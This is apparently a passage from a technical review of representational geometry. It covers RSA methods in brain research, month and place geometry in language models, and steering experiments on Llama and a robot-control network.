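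Noise often adds more to some squared distances than to others, which can change their order and so distort a rank correlation. Adding the same amount to every squared distance would matter much less. Suppose three stimuli all have a true squared distance of 10 from one another, and we measure 50 voxels. If the noise variance in each voxel is 0.1 for the first two stimuli and 0.2 for the third, because we showed it half as often, the expected squared distance is 20 between the first two and 25 between the third and either of the others. The third stimulus appears farther from the other two only because we have less data on it.

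The remedy is to measure the difference twice, in separate runs, and take the inner product of the two estimates:

(δ + ε₁) · (δ + ε₂).

If the noise in the two runs is independent, the terms that contain noise average to zero and leave ‖δ‖². In the example, all three expected values are now 10. Identical patterns give values scattered around zero, some of them negative. For most fMRI data, *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* recommends the crossnobis distance, a version of this that also allows for correlations in the noise between voxels. But cross-validation only removes what differs between runs. If the animals in a set of pictures are all brighter than the tools, they are brighter in every run, so the distances will still include the effect of brightness. Removing that effect requires different pictures, as in Ritchie and Op de Beeck's design.

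Using the same few stimuli also limits what we can conclude. Haupt and colleagues used eight letters, which form only 28 pairs. If a correlation is consistent across 15 people, it would probably recur with new people, but that doesn't show whether it would recur with new letters. *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* develops a method for assessing whether results generalize to both new people and new stimuli, by resampling both many times. Simply resampling both at once counts the measurement noise three times, which makes real differences between models harder to detect, so the method subtracts the excess.

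Researchers' choices can also create structure. Kieval discusses an analysis of IT that included only the voxels that responded most strongly to pictures. With a small number of voxels, faces and bodies formed clear clusters in the RDM, but with 10,000 the clusters had almost disappeared. The additional voxels may have contributed mostly noise, in which case leaving them out was right. But if we choose the number of voxels that gives the clearest categories, we can't cite their clarity as a finding. Using separate data to choose the voxels avoids this circularity, though it doesn't tell us which voxels carry signals that later areas use.

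### Errors and common causes

A common cause is the hardest explanation to exclude. A person who is alert may have more distinct patterns in visual cortex and also press the button sooner, with neither affecting the other. Taking the reaction times from a different group of people rules this out, but then we can't test whether a particular pattern led to a particular response. *Differential destinations, dynamics, and functions of high- and low-order features* compares trials within each person. In early visual cortex, a stronger signal about an object's category went with a faster response on the same trial, from about 210 milliseconds after the object appeared. Comparing repeated presentations of the same object would also hold the picture constant, but alertness could still vary.

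Errors can provide a more specific test. Suppose a person sees a dog and has to call it a cat, a dog or a truck. If later processing depends on where the dog's pattern falls, the pattern should tend to lie closer to the cats when the person wrongly says "cat" and closer to the trucks when the person says "truck". A lapse of attention would weaken the pattern, but there is no obvious reason why it would shift the pattern towards the answer the person is about to give. Because people make few errors, the experimenter has to use the same number of correct and wrong trials. Otherwise, a decoder will do worse on the wrong trials because it has less data, even if the geometry is the same. The experimenter should also look early in the trial, before the decision can feed back to visual areas.

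Even a shift towards the wrong answer wouldn't show that the decision depends on the recorded area. An earlier area might have misclassified the dog as a cat and passed the error to both the recorded area and the area that makes the decision, much as the signal about ripeness spilled over into a neighbouring area in Pohl and colleagues' example. Only interfering with the recorded area could rule this out.

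## Geometry observed in trained language and vision models

When a brain area's geometry matches behaviour, it is hard to rule out a common cause of both, partly because nobody has a record of everything that shaped the brain. But we know roughly what text language models learned from, so we can check whether the text alone would produce their geometry. In the best-known examples, which concern colours, places, dates and the calendar, the text would produce much of the geometry.

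### Colours, places and dates

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, used RSA to compare words for colours with the colours they name. In their dataset, 51 people had named 330 colour samples. For each of the 18 most common names, they took the samples given that name and averaged their positions in a colour space where distance corresponds to how different two colours look. They put the names into simple sentences, such as "the skirt is red", and recorded the activity of BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words.

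Kendall's rank correlation between the two tables was 0.24 in BERT's best layer and 0.23 for fastText, which gives each word one fixed pattern based on the words that appear near it. BERT's processing of the sentences therefore added very little by this measure. The correlation also came mostly from broad groups. Violet was close to purple, lavender and pink and far from black and olive, but the order within such groups did not consistently match between the tables. Comparisons between brain activity and similarity judgments have the same limitation.

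Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through Llama-2 models and fitted a linear decoder to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the residual stream. On places not used for fitting, the decoder for the largest model had an R² of 0.91, meaning it accounted for 91 percent of the variation in the coordinates. R² was 0.84 for the years in which historical figures died, but only 0.36 for locations within New York City. Nonlinear decoders did hardly any better.

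The decoder uses only two of the thousands of directions in which the patterns can vary, so its success is weak evidence about the distances between patterns. Gurnee and Tegmark found that the patterns varied most along directions that separated different types of thing. The patterns for a lake and the town on its shore might therefore be far apart in the layer even though the decoder assigns them the same location.

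Gurnee and Tegmark also point out that the map might come from the decoder rather than the model. Suppose a model has only a separate direction for each country. The decoder can learn to output France's average latitude when the "France" direction is active, and do the same for every other country. The map would look quite good even if the model didn't represent France as being next to Spain. To test this, they left out one country at a time when fitting the decoder. It then tended to place the missing country in the right direction relative to others but at the wrong coordinates, which they consider weak evidence that the model itself contains spatial information.

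Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with fixed word patterns in place of a language model's activity. One version averaged the patterns for the words in each name. Another used patterns for Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places or people with the same name. For the places and people that had such an article pattern, the results were:

| Source of the patterns | R² for latitude, longitude | Median error for places | R² for year of death |
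|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged over the words in a name | 0.48, 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Wikipedia article patterns | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Word associations carry information about geography because people write about nearby places in similar terms. For example, the GloVe vectors for names of places further east were closer to those for British spellings such as "organising", while the vectors for names of places further west were closer to those for American universities.

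A high R² is also less impressive than it looks, because always answering with the average coordinates of the correct country gives an R² of about 0.96. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, no decoder did as well as guessing the average position of the missing places.

The language models may still contain something closer to a map. The article patterns match Pythia's R², but their median error is twice as large. Barenholtz also removed from Llama-2's activity everything that a place's country could linearly predict. A new decoder could still partly predict where places lie within a country, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what fixed word patterns could predict lowered these to 0.46 and 0.39. Simple word associations therefore don't explain all of the decoder's accuracy, although richer associations might. Barenholtz concludes only that accurate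 decoding can't settle the question.

### Loops in the calendar

In 2024, Engels and colleagues reported that language models arrange their representations of the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. The circles are visible when we plot the representations along the two axes on which they vary most.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) measured how well such loops match a model's outputs. They asked the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activity patterns for all questions with the same answer. In a late layer, these averages formed a loop in weekday order. The outputs also formed a loop, because the model gave most of the probability not assigned to the correct day, such as Friday, to neighbouring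 days.

They then fitted a smooth curve through each set of averages and compared distances between the same items:

| Items | Correlation using distances along the activity curve | Correlation using straight-line distances |
|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The output distances were always measured along the curve. Since an RDM normally contains straight-line distances, ordinary RSA would miss much of this agreement. But a correlation near 1 is fairly easy to get here, because any two curves that pass through the same items in the same order, at fairly even intervals, will produce one. The high values therefore show mainly that the activity and the outputs follow the same order.

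Wurgaft and colleagues also studied a network that models video of a simulated car, where the variable is the car's position instead of the day or month. In their main experiments, they change the activity to test whether the loops affect behaviour.

### How text produces a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain these shapes using word embeddings, simple models that assign one fixed pattern to each word. Let P_ij be the probability that words i and j appear near each other, and P_i and P_j their overall frequencies. Training makes the inner product of the two words' patterns approximate

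M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½(P_ij + P_i P_j)].

M_ij is zero if the words appear together as often as expected by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often.

Suppose that how often two words for times of year appear together depends only on how far apart those times are. In a made-up example with four seasons, a season's name appears near itself 86 percent more often than chance predicts, near a neighbouring season's name 22 percent more often, and near the opposite season's name 18 percent less often. M is then 0.6 for a season with itself, 0.2 for neighbouring seasons and −0.2 for opposite seasons.

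If the embedding has enough dimensions to reproduce these values exactly, the squared distance between patterns i and j is M_ii + M_jj − 2M_ij. This gives 0.8 for neighbouring seasons and 1.6 for opposite ones, so the distances are 0.89 and 1.26. The four seasons are therefore the corners of a square, and they lie on a circle in seasonal order. An RDM of this embedding would contain only information already in the word counts.

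With twelve months, the calculation gives more than a circle. If x is a month's position in the year, running from −1 to 1, its coordinates on the main axes are proportional to

a₁cos(πx), a₁sin(πx), a₂cos(2πx), a₂sin(2πx), and so on.

The first pair of coordinates traces a circle once a year, the next pair twice a year, and later pairs more often. In Wikipedia, co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially as the gap between months grows. For many evenly spaced words, this makes a_n proportional to 1/√(1 + σ²π²n²), where σ is the gap over which the exponential falls by a factor of about 2.7. If σ is six months, a₁ is 1.9 times a₂ and 2.9 times a₃. A plot of the two strongest axes therefore shows a circle, and the other axes add smaller, faster oscillations.

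Years don't repeat, so the same reasoning predicts an open, rippled curve for them. Karkada and colleagues found one in embeddings trained on Wikipedia. The curve has kinks around the two world wars, because Wikipedia covers the wars so heavily that how often two years appear together no longer depends only on the gap between them. The theory also explains why linear decoders recover dates and coordinates so easily, since a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line.

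The predicted shapes also match the activity of Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters. But some of Gemma's geometry came from how its text is split into tokens. Years with the same final digits had similar patterns because the model receives each digit as a separate token. For US states, the axis with the most variation mainly separated two-token names, such as "West Virginia", from the rest.

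To test whether the month circle depends on months appearing together, Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still arranged the months in a circle. The use of other words also varies with the seasons, so "December" and "January" can end up close together because both appear near "ski". Adding ten seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to recover the order, whereas adding number words did not help.

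### Why the statistics are not the whole explanation

The same word statistics can produce different geometries, depending on how much room a network has. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks to compress a list of the words in a passage and then reconstruct it. The list covered 10,000 words, and the compressed pattern had far fewer dimensions. If w_i is the direction for word i and b_i a constant, the network's output for that word, before negative values become zero, is

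Σ_j (w_i · w_j)f_j + b_i,

where f_j is 1 if word j is in the passage and 0 otherwise.

Since there are more words than dimensions, the words' directions can't all be at right angles, and one word's presence affects the outputs for others. This effect can improve the reconstruction. For example, "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so it helps if their directions have a positive inner product, so that the presence of "December" raises the output for "Christmas". With 1,000 dimensions, the network arranged the months in a circle.

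In a smaller experiment with twelve features whose correlations formed a cycle, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had up to five dimensions. With six to ten, it arranged them in pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. With twelve, it put every feature at right angles to the others, so all the distances were equal, even though the correlations in the data did not change with the number of dimensions. Penalising large weights favours arrangements that follow the data's correlations, because they require smaller weights.

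This network also shows that a shape can arise from statistics and still be used. The output stage depends directly on the inner products, so moving "Christmas" away from "December" would change the reconstruction. The circular arrangement helps the network work out which words occur together, but nothing in the network uses it to calculate which month comes four months after January.

### What a statistical origin rules out

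If the text would have produced a month circle anyway, the circle's existence is not evidence that a language model uses it for calendar arithmetic. Nor does it show that the model has learned about time from anything other than patterns of words. The model may still use the circle, and Karkada and colleagues, citing experiments by others, argue that language models do use such shapes in their computations.

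Some shapes do not come from co-occurrence in the data, which makes them better evidence that a network uses its geometry. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to state the direction from one US city to another, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so co-occurrence could not have given nearby cities similar representations. The network still learned the cities' coordinates, and a linear decoder predicted those of held-out cities with an R² of 0.98. Subtracting coordinates is an easy way to do the task. Accuracy fell from 98 to 22 percent when the researchers removed the directions in the representation that encoded coordinates, and was still 93 percent when they kept only those directions.

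Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two origins apart by checking whether a shape matches the co-occurrences in the data. This check is less useful for the circle of months in a large language model, because the training text contains co-occurrences that could produce the circle and probably also many passages that require counting months. Both could have contributed.

Departures from the simple statistics may be more informative. In word embeddings, "May" sits in the wrong place on the circle of months because it is also a verb. Karkada and colleagues found that when a language model receives "May" in a sentence about months, the circle becomes more regular in later layers. The model's processing must have changed the geometry, although this change might only reflect subtler statistics about how words appear in context.

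### Do different models converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Huh and co-workers, claims that large AI models converge on one geometry because they all approximate the same reality. According to Landau and Keren, Huh and co-workers found that as models become larger and perform better, they match more closely in which inputs they represent as similar, even when a language model is compared with a vision model.

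A larger network can score higher on a similarity measure such as centered kernel alignment (CKA) without resembling another network more closely. If two networks with d units each respond to 1,000 inputs with random, unrelated patterns, their expected CKA is about d/(d + 1,000), which is 0.09 for 100 units and 0.80 for 4,000. This happens because random patterns across many units are all about equally far apart, so the two networks' tables of similarities between inputs look almost the same. Shuffling the inputs for one of the 4,000-unit networks would reveal the problem, because the score would stay at about 0.80.

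Landau and Keren report that Gröger and co-workers (2026) proved that the scope for accidental matches grows with model size. When Gröger and co-workers corrected for this, many of the earlier signs of convergence disappeared. Some similarity in local structure remained, so inputs that are close neighbours in one model may still tend to be close neighbours in another, even if the larger arrangement differs.

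For language models, shared data could explain the remaining agreement. The same regularities in text produce a circle of months both in a word embedding, which is a table of fixed patterns, and in Gemma, which processes whole sentences. Agreement between language and vision models is harder to explain this way because they learn from different material, but that material may contain similar regularities. For example, snow often appears both in photographs of skis and in articles about skiing.

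Training networks on the same inputs to do different tasks could separate the influence of the data from that of the task. Any geometry the networks still shared would probably come from the data. When Lampinen and colleagues trained small networks this way, the geometry depended on the task. Even so, if two language models represented mostly the same words as neighbours, that wouldn't show that they use those words in the same way.

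## Interventions in artificial networks

Researchers can test whether a network uses its geometry by changing its activity patterns while it runs and observing the output. They call this steering. Because the experimenter chooses the change, a common cause can't explain the result, whereas one could explain a correlation between recorded activity and behaviour.

The conclusion we can draw from a successful intervention depends on what it changed. Replacing a model's pattern for Monday with its pattern for Friday tests whether later layers use the pattern, which they would do even if they only looked up each pattern in a table and ignored the distances between them. Adding a vector to a pattern tests whether a direction matters. To test whether a distance matters, we have to move two patterns relative to each other.

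### Adding the same vector to every country

*Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) examines how GPT2-Medium, a small language model, answers questions such as "What is the capital of Poland?" Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward part, which works on one token at a time and also adds its result to the residual stream. The researchers applied the model's output stage after every layer to see which word the model would have produced if it had stopped there. After layer 18, the top word was "Poland". The feed-forward part of layer 19 then added a vector, and the top word became "Warsaw".

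They saved this vector and tried it on texts that had nothing to do with capitals, such as "table mug free China" repeated several times. The model would normally continue with "China". When they replaced the feed-forward outputs in layers 18 to 23 with the saved vector, "Beijing" became the most likely word instead. They did the same with vectors for capitalising a word and for putting a verb in the past tense:

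| Task | Target became the most likely word | No real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Capitalising a word | 53.5% | 4% |
| Past tense | 7.8% | 19% |

In the remaining cases, the target usually became more likely without ranking first. For countries, its typical rank rose from about tenth to third. Merullo and colleagues suspect that many of the failures involve countries rarely mentioned in the training text, so the model never learned a strong link to their capitals. They found this mechanism only for relations in which each item has one partner, such as countries and their capitals.

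The experiment isolates a direction and says little about distances between countries. If we add the same vector v to the patterns a and b, the distance between them stays the same, because

‖(a + v) − (b + v)‖ = ‖a − b‖.

If a layer only added this vector to every country's pattern, the model's answers would change from countries to capitals but the RDM would stay the same, so RSA would not detect what the layer did.

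Williams somewhat speculatively considers a stronger possibility. When the prompt gives France and Paris as an example, the model might work out the step from the France pattern to the Paris pattern and then take the same step from Poland, which would mean it uses a relation between two patterns. But Merullo and colleagues' results don't require this explanation. The feed-forward weights could store a "capital" vector that the model adds whenever the text requires a capital.

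An older way to test vector arithmetic is to calculate the step between two words, add it to a third, and look for the nearest word. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) scores a language model's patterns this way for relations such as capitals, currencies and family. The researchers search for the nearest word themselves, so a correct result doesn't show that anything in the model compares distances. Merullo and colleagues' intervention is more informative because the model's own later layers produce the answer.

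### Steering along a curve

Wurgaft and colleagues tested whether the path taken between two activity patterns matters. They had already found that, in Llama 3.1, distances along a curve through the activity patterns matched distances between the model's outputs more closely than straight-line distances did.

They reduced the activity patterns in layer 28 to the 64 dimensions with the most variance, then fitted the activity curve, which they call the activation manifold, to the average pattern for each answer. The output for each question is a list of probabilities, one for each day and one for all other words together. They took the square root of each probability and fitted a second curve to the averages of the resulting lists. The straight-line distance between two lists of square roots, divided by √2, is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 for probabilities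 that don't overlap.

The Hellinger distance was measured along the curve, which matters because the straight-line distance can't exceed 1. Suppose the model always gives 90 percent probability to the correct day and 5 percent to each neighbouring day. In a straight line, the output for Friday is then 0.76 from the output for Saturday, 0.97 from Sunday's and 1 from Monday's, so Sunday and Monday are almost equally far from Friday. Along the curve, each further day adds the same distance.

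For the steering experiment, they gave the model an ordinary question and replaced its pattern at the last token with each of 50 patterns on a path from one day's average to another's. If h₀ and h₁ are the two averages, the straight path consists of the points

(1 − t)h₀ + t h₁, with t running from 0 to 1.

The curved path moves evenly along the fitted curve. If the two days are at positions u₀ and u₁ on the curve, and s(u) is the pattern at position u, it consists of the points

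s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁).

On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved steadily from each day to the next. On straight paths, it tended to jump between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle some unrelated words became more likely than any of the days.

To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues compared the output p at each point with the closest output q on the curve of natural outputs, using

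−ln Σ √(p_i q_i).

This is 0 if the two are identical. They call the total over the path its energy, so a low-energy path produces outputs much like the model's usual ones.

They then worked in reverse, starting from a path along the output curve, such as the one from Thursday to Sunday, and searching for activity patterns that would make the model produce those outputs. They used an R² score, where 1 is a perfect match, to measure how closely the resulting path followed the activity curve, and compared the path with a straight line.

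| Items | Energy, curved path | Energy, straight path | R², path fitted to outputs | R², straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Curved paths had lower energy in all four tasks, by a factor of 2.8 on average. The paths fitted to outputs bent towards the activity curve. Wurgaft and colleagues conclude that the two curves reflect the same underlying structure, and that steering should follow it.

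### How much depends on the curve?

The curved path has a built-in advantage because, unlike the straight path, it runs exactly through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday on its way from Monday to Thursday. If replacing the pattern works at all, the model should answer "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" at those points.

A made-up example shows how little the later layers need to do to produce the difference. Suppose the seven days lie evenly around a circle with a radius of 1. The output stage computes a weighted sum for each day, with weights equal to ten times that day's position, and the probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these sums. At Monday's point, it gives Monday 96 percent, and Sunday and Tuesday 2 percent each. Halfway from Monday to Thursday, it gives:

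| Path | Tuesday and Wednesday | Monday and Thursday | The other three days together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the circle | 50% each | 0.1% each | almost 0 |
| Straight from Monday to Thursday | 40% each | 9% each | 3% |
| Straight from day to day | 50% each | 0.1% each | almost 0 |

The long straight path gives vaguer outputs because it passes close to the centre of the circle, where all seven sums are small. But the output stage has fixed weights and doesn't compare one day's pattern with another's, so moving Tuesday's pattern would not change the output at Monday's point. The more natural outputs on the curved path are therefore not evidence that the network uses distances between days.

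A fairer comparison would be between the circle and a path of short straight steps from each day to the next. In the last row, that path does as well as the circle. If the same were true in Llama, the benefit would come from passing through the intermediate days, and the exact shape of the curve between them would hardly matter.

Choosing layer 28 makes a match with the outputs easier to get. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so by that point the model has done most of its processing and has probably settled on an answer. The patterns also came from the place where the model gives its answer, and the researchers grouped them by the correct answer. The experiment therefore shows how patterns for different answers turn into outputs, but not whether the model uses the circle to work out that four days after Monday is Friday. Wurgaft and colleagues acknowledge that they only manipulated outputs directly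 and leave the intermediate steps of a calculation to future work.

The interventions also differed in how much of the pattern they replaced. Those on straight paths replaced the entire pattern, which removed anything specific to the question, while those on curved paths replaced only the 64 main dimensions and kept the rest. This could account for part of the gap in energy. It probably doesn't account for all of it, since it affects the ends of the path as well as the middle, but unrelated words took over near the middle.

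The reverse experiment is less vulnerable to the first objection, because the search began from a straight line and nothing forced it to pass through the averages for the days in between. But the outputs don't fully determine the patterns. The search could adjust 32 dimensions, while eight probabilities that sum to 1 contain only seven free numbers, so for any one question many patterns would produce the same output. The R² score also covers only the directions in which the activity curve itself extends, so departures in other directions don't affect it. A score of 0.77 is therefore good evidence that the outputs favour something like the curve, but it does not rule out quite different paths.

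In the age task, distances along the two curves correlated at 0.999, but the path fitted to outputs followed the activity curve much less closely than in the other tasks. So even an almost perfect correlation between distances doesn't measure how tightly the outputs constrain the activity.

The video experiment has a more serious problem, because its measure of "behaviour" was calculated from the network's activity. Wurgaft and colleagues trained a network to predict the next frame of a simulation in which a car tries to escape from a valley. They report a correlation of 0.99 between distances along the activity curve and along the behaviour curve, compared with 0.06 for straight-line activity distances. But they assigned each car position a probability based on how close the network's activity pattern was to the average pattern for that position. The correlation therefore compares the activity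 geometry with a measure derived from it. The reverse experiment on this network has the same problem, since the patterns that produce the desired "behaviour" are the ones at the right distances from points on the activity curve.

The images from the network's own decoder are better evidence. The car looked blurred or its position was ambiguous on the straight path, but it moved smoothly up the hill on the curved path. Because the images came from the network itself, this difference doesn't depend on how the researchers defined behaviour.

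Finally, they steered Llama using a geometry that could not have come from associations learned in training. They assigned arbitrary words to the squares of a 5-by-5 grid and gave the model 2,048 words from a random walk across it. The model's patterns for the words came to form a curved sheet that reflected the grid. Moving a pattern along the sheet in one direction shifted the model's predictions only up or down the grid, and moving it in the other direction shifted them only sideways. This shows that later layers use the two coordinates separately. As with the days, the intervention moved one pattern and left the distances between the words unchanged.

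### Comparing two patterns in attention

A transformer processes its activity through attention as well as through fixed weights. Attention uses the inner product of a query and a key, so its result depends on how two patterns of activity lie relative to each other.

Gurnee and co-workers (2026) describe a case of this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. A language model that writes text in lines of limited width has to decide when to start a new line, and attention makes use of the angles between curved codes for position to do so. A simplified example shows how this can work. Suppose that a count of n characters lies at n degrees on a circle of radius 1, and that a line width of n characters does too, once attention has applied its weights. The inner product is then the cosine of the angle between the count and the width:

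| Characters so far | Lines of 60 characters | Lines of 80 characters |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 70 | already too long | 0.98 |

If the model starts a new line when the value passes 0.98, moving the pattern for the width would change what the model does at a given count, even if the count's own pattern stayed in place. A readout that looked up a response for each count could not behave this way.

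This is the kind of process that Facchin required, because both patterns exist at the same time and a concrete operation compares them. But the model compares them after turning them into queries and keys, so the angle that matters may differ from the angle in the residual stream. Even the angle between a query and a key can vary without changing what the model does, for the reason that Yao and colleagues gave. The model depends on the inner product, which an RDM of the residual stream could fail to capture.

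### A robot that turns the other way

In the examples so far, moving a pattern towards a value also moved the output towards that value. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found the opposite in MolmoBot, a network that controls a robot arm using camera images, a written instruction and readings from the robot's joints.

The robot's wrist can turn from −172.8 to +172.8 degrees. The wrist's directions at the two ends of this range differ by only about 14 degrees, but the network's patterns for them are far apart. The patterns form an open arc, whereas those for weekdays form a closed loop. The open arc matches how the wrist moves, because the wrist can't turn past its limits and has to go nearly all the way round to get from one end to the other. The network also receives the joint's angle as a number that doesn't wrap around, which is probably why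 the arc stays open.

The researchers changed the activity to match a wrist turned a further 20 or 40 degrees. The robot responded by turning its wrist in the opposite direction, by about a third of a degree for each degree of the edit. When they applied the edit at every step, these corrections added up until the wrist was turned the wrong way by 1.0 to 1.3 times the size of the edit.

This makes sense if the network uses the pattern as an estimate of the wrist's current angle. If the wrist is where it should be and the edit makes the estimate 40 degrees too high, the network will turn the wrist back to correct an error that doesn't exist. The experiment is therefore fairly strong evidence that the robot relies on the pattern corresponding to the real angle. A larger shift along the arc also produced a larger correction, so the network is sensitive to how far the pattern moves in this direction.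 But the edit changes the pattern for one moment and doesn't test whether the network compares that pattern with patterns for other angles.

For the gripper, the researchers worked backwards from the output, searching for a vector that would reverse the command to open or close without moving the arm's joints. Activity formed one cluster when the gripper was open and another when it was closed, and the vectors they found pointed from one cluster towards the other. A single direction accounted for about 70 percent of the variation among these vectors. Adding that direction alone reversed the command but also moved the arm somewhat, and preventing this required further directions, so the intervention isolates a direction only approximately.

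A decoder can read both the wrist's angle and the gripper's state from the network's activity, but the researchers couldn't tell from its accuracy that one acts as an estimate and the other as a command. They learned this only by changing the activity and watching the robot.

Another of their results shows why we shouldn't expect distances in activity to mirror physical distances uniformly. The network encodes the distance to the object it has to pick up along two directions that are almost at right angles. Activity varies along one when the object is more than about 15 centimetres away, and along the other when it is closer. A movement of ten centimetres can therefore shift the activity in a different direction depending on where it starts. Removing 32 directions that carried information about far distances reduced a decoder's R² for those distances from 0.84 to almost zero, but left it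 at 0.71 for near ones. This test measured only what decoders could recover, so it doesn't establish that the robot uses the two codes separately.

The researchers found similar geometry in two other robot-control models when they ran all three on recordings of real robots. They also searched for vectors that would reverse the gripper command on these recordings, and in all three models the vectors again separated opening from closing. But a recorded robot can't respond to an edit, so the evidence that the network corrects for a false wrist angle comes only from the simulated robot.

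### Geometry that forms but goes unused

A geometry can closely reflect a task's structure without helping the network do the task. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, using the same kind of random walk as Wurgaft and colleagues. They gave four open models (three versions of Gemma 3 and one of OLMo 2) sequences of arbitrary words from walks over grids and lines.

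To check that the geometry had formed, they compared the squared distances between words that are neighbours on the grid with those between all pairs of words:

Σ over neighbours ‖h_i − h_j‖² / Σ over all pairs ‖h_i − h_j‖².

A lower value means the patterns for neighbouring words lie closer together. For four words on a 2-by-2 grid, the value is 0.67 if all the patterns are equally far apart and 0.5 if they form a square. The second measure was the correlation between distances in activity and the number of steps between words on the grid. As the models read more of the walk, their patterns came to resemble the grid by both measures.

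The models then had to continue the walk with a word from a neighbouring square. They did this reliably when the walk was part of their own response and they only had to carry on. They struggled when the walk was in the user's message and they had to begin a new response, although only a few formatting tokens came in between. The geometry was just as clear in the second case, if anything slightly clearer.

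In a second task, the models saw examples of a rule after the walk, such as replacing each word with the word two squares below it, and had to apply the rule to another word. Even in the best cases, on a 4-by-4 grid, accuracy was only about 40 percent. For a rule that moves one square, guessing any word that had appeared next to the given one would achieve 33 percent. When Lepori and colleagues instead listed each word's coordinates in the prompt, accuracy rose substantially, to more than 75 percent for some models. The models could therefore often learn the rule, and failed mainly because they couldn't get the layout from the walk.

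Lepori and colleagues conclude that the geometry is "largely inert" in these tasks. They tested this through behaviour rather than by changing the activity, so they can't rule out that the geometry had an influence too weak to produce correct answers. Their measurements suggest that the model formed the right distances during the walk but only partly preserved them in the later examples of the rule, where it needed them. When the same words appeared again in those examples, their patterns reflected the grid less well than they had during the walk.

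Wurgaft and colleagues' success in steering Llama across a grid need not conflict with Lepori and colleagues' result. The steering changed Llama's prediction of the next word in the walk, which was the one task where Lepori and colleagues' models also used the grid successfully. The same geometry can evidently affect one prediction and be of little use for another, so we can only say whether a model uses it for a particular task.

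Even success at continuing the walk is weak evidence that a model uses the distances, because the model could find an earlier occurrence of the current word and repeat a word that appeared next to it, without any map of the grid. The steering result is stronger evidence because steering changed the pattern directly.

*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026), a study of Gemma 2, offers a possible reason for this selectivity. It finds that how geometry changes over a text depends on the kind of task in the text, and proposes that models learn a toolkit of separate mechanisms. If so, a mechanism that applies rules from examples might not have access to a geometry that formed while another mechanism was predicting a walk.

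Lepori and colleagues also tested several reasoning models from 2025, which write out intermediate steps before answering. Some did much better than the open models on lines, but all did badly on grids. The researchers couldn't examine these models' internal activity, so they couldn't determine whether a suitable geometry was present.

### Training the geometry itself

Training is a more direct way than steering to test whether the arrangement of patterns matters, because it can rearrange many patterns relative to one another, while steering usually moves one at a time.

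Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, did this with a text version of the task that Courellis and colleagues gave to their patients. On each trial, a model receives one of four invented words, such as "baf" or "teq", answers "left" or "right", and is told how much money it has won. Occasionally, without warning, all the correct answers reverse. A model that has learned that the answers reverse together should need only one mistake to switch its answers for the other three words. Zeng and Wang counted a session as showing inference if the model answered better than chance on the first trial after such a mistake.

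In sessions that showed inference, the models' geometry was more regular. A decoder trained to identify the current rule from one pair of words was right on other words 85 percent of the time in these sessions and 75 percent of the time in the remaining sessions. Bernardi and colleagues found the same kind of generalisation in monkeys. In both cases, successful inference might produce the geometry instead of depending on it.

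To address this, Zeng and Wang trained models to have the geometry, without training them to predict any text from the task. The training rewards parallel steps, as in the earlier example of two images in two contexts. In the square, the step from context 1 to context 2 is (0, 1) for both images, so the two steps are parallel and their cosine is 1. With separate neurons, the steps are (−1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0, 1), and their cosine is 0. The training pushes such cosines towards 1 for the current rule, the response and the outcome of each trial. For comparison, Zeng and Wang also trained models in the ordinary way, to predict sequences from the task.

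| Training | Sessions that showed inference | Accuracy on the first trial after the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 0.45 |
| Geometry only | 43.2% | 0.63 |
| Predicting task sequences | 76.1% | 0.77 |

The benefit of the geometric training depended on which layers received it. Training the lower layers this way raised accuracy by only 0.05, which was not statistically significant. Training the middle layers raised accuracy by 0.17, and training the higher layers raised it by 0.21. Ordinary training had also improved the geometry most in these layers.

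Of the interventions described here, this one comes closest to testing whether relations between patterns matter. It changed how the patterns for different words lie relative to each other, and the model became better at applying a mistake on one word to its answers for others. But it targeted parallel directions rather than distances. Patterns arranged in a square or in a long, thin rectangle satisfy the training equally well, although the distances between them differ greatly.

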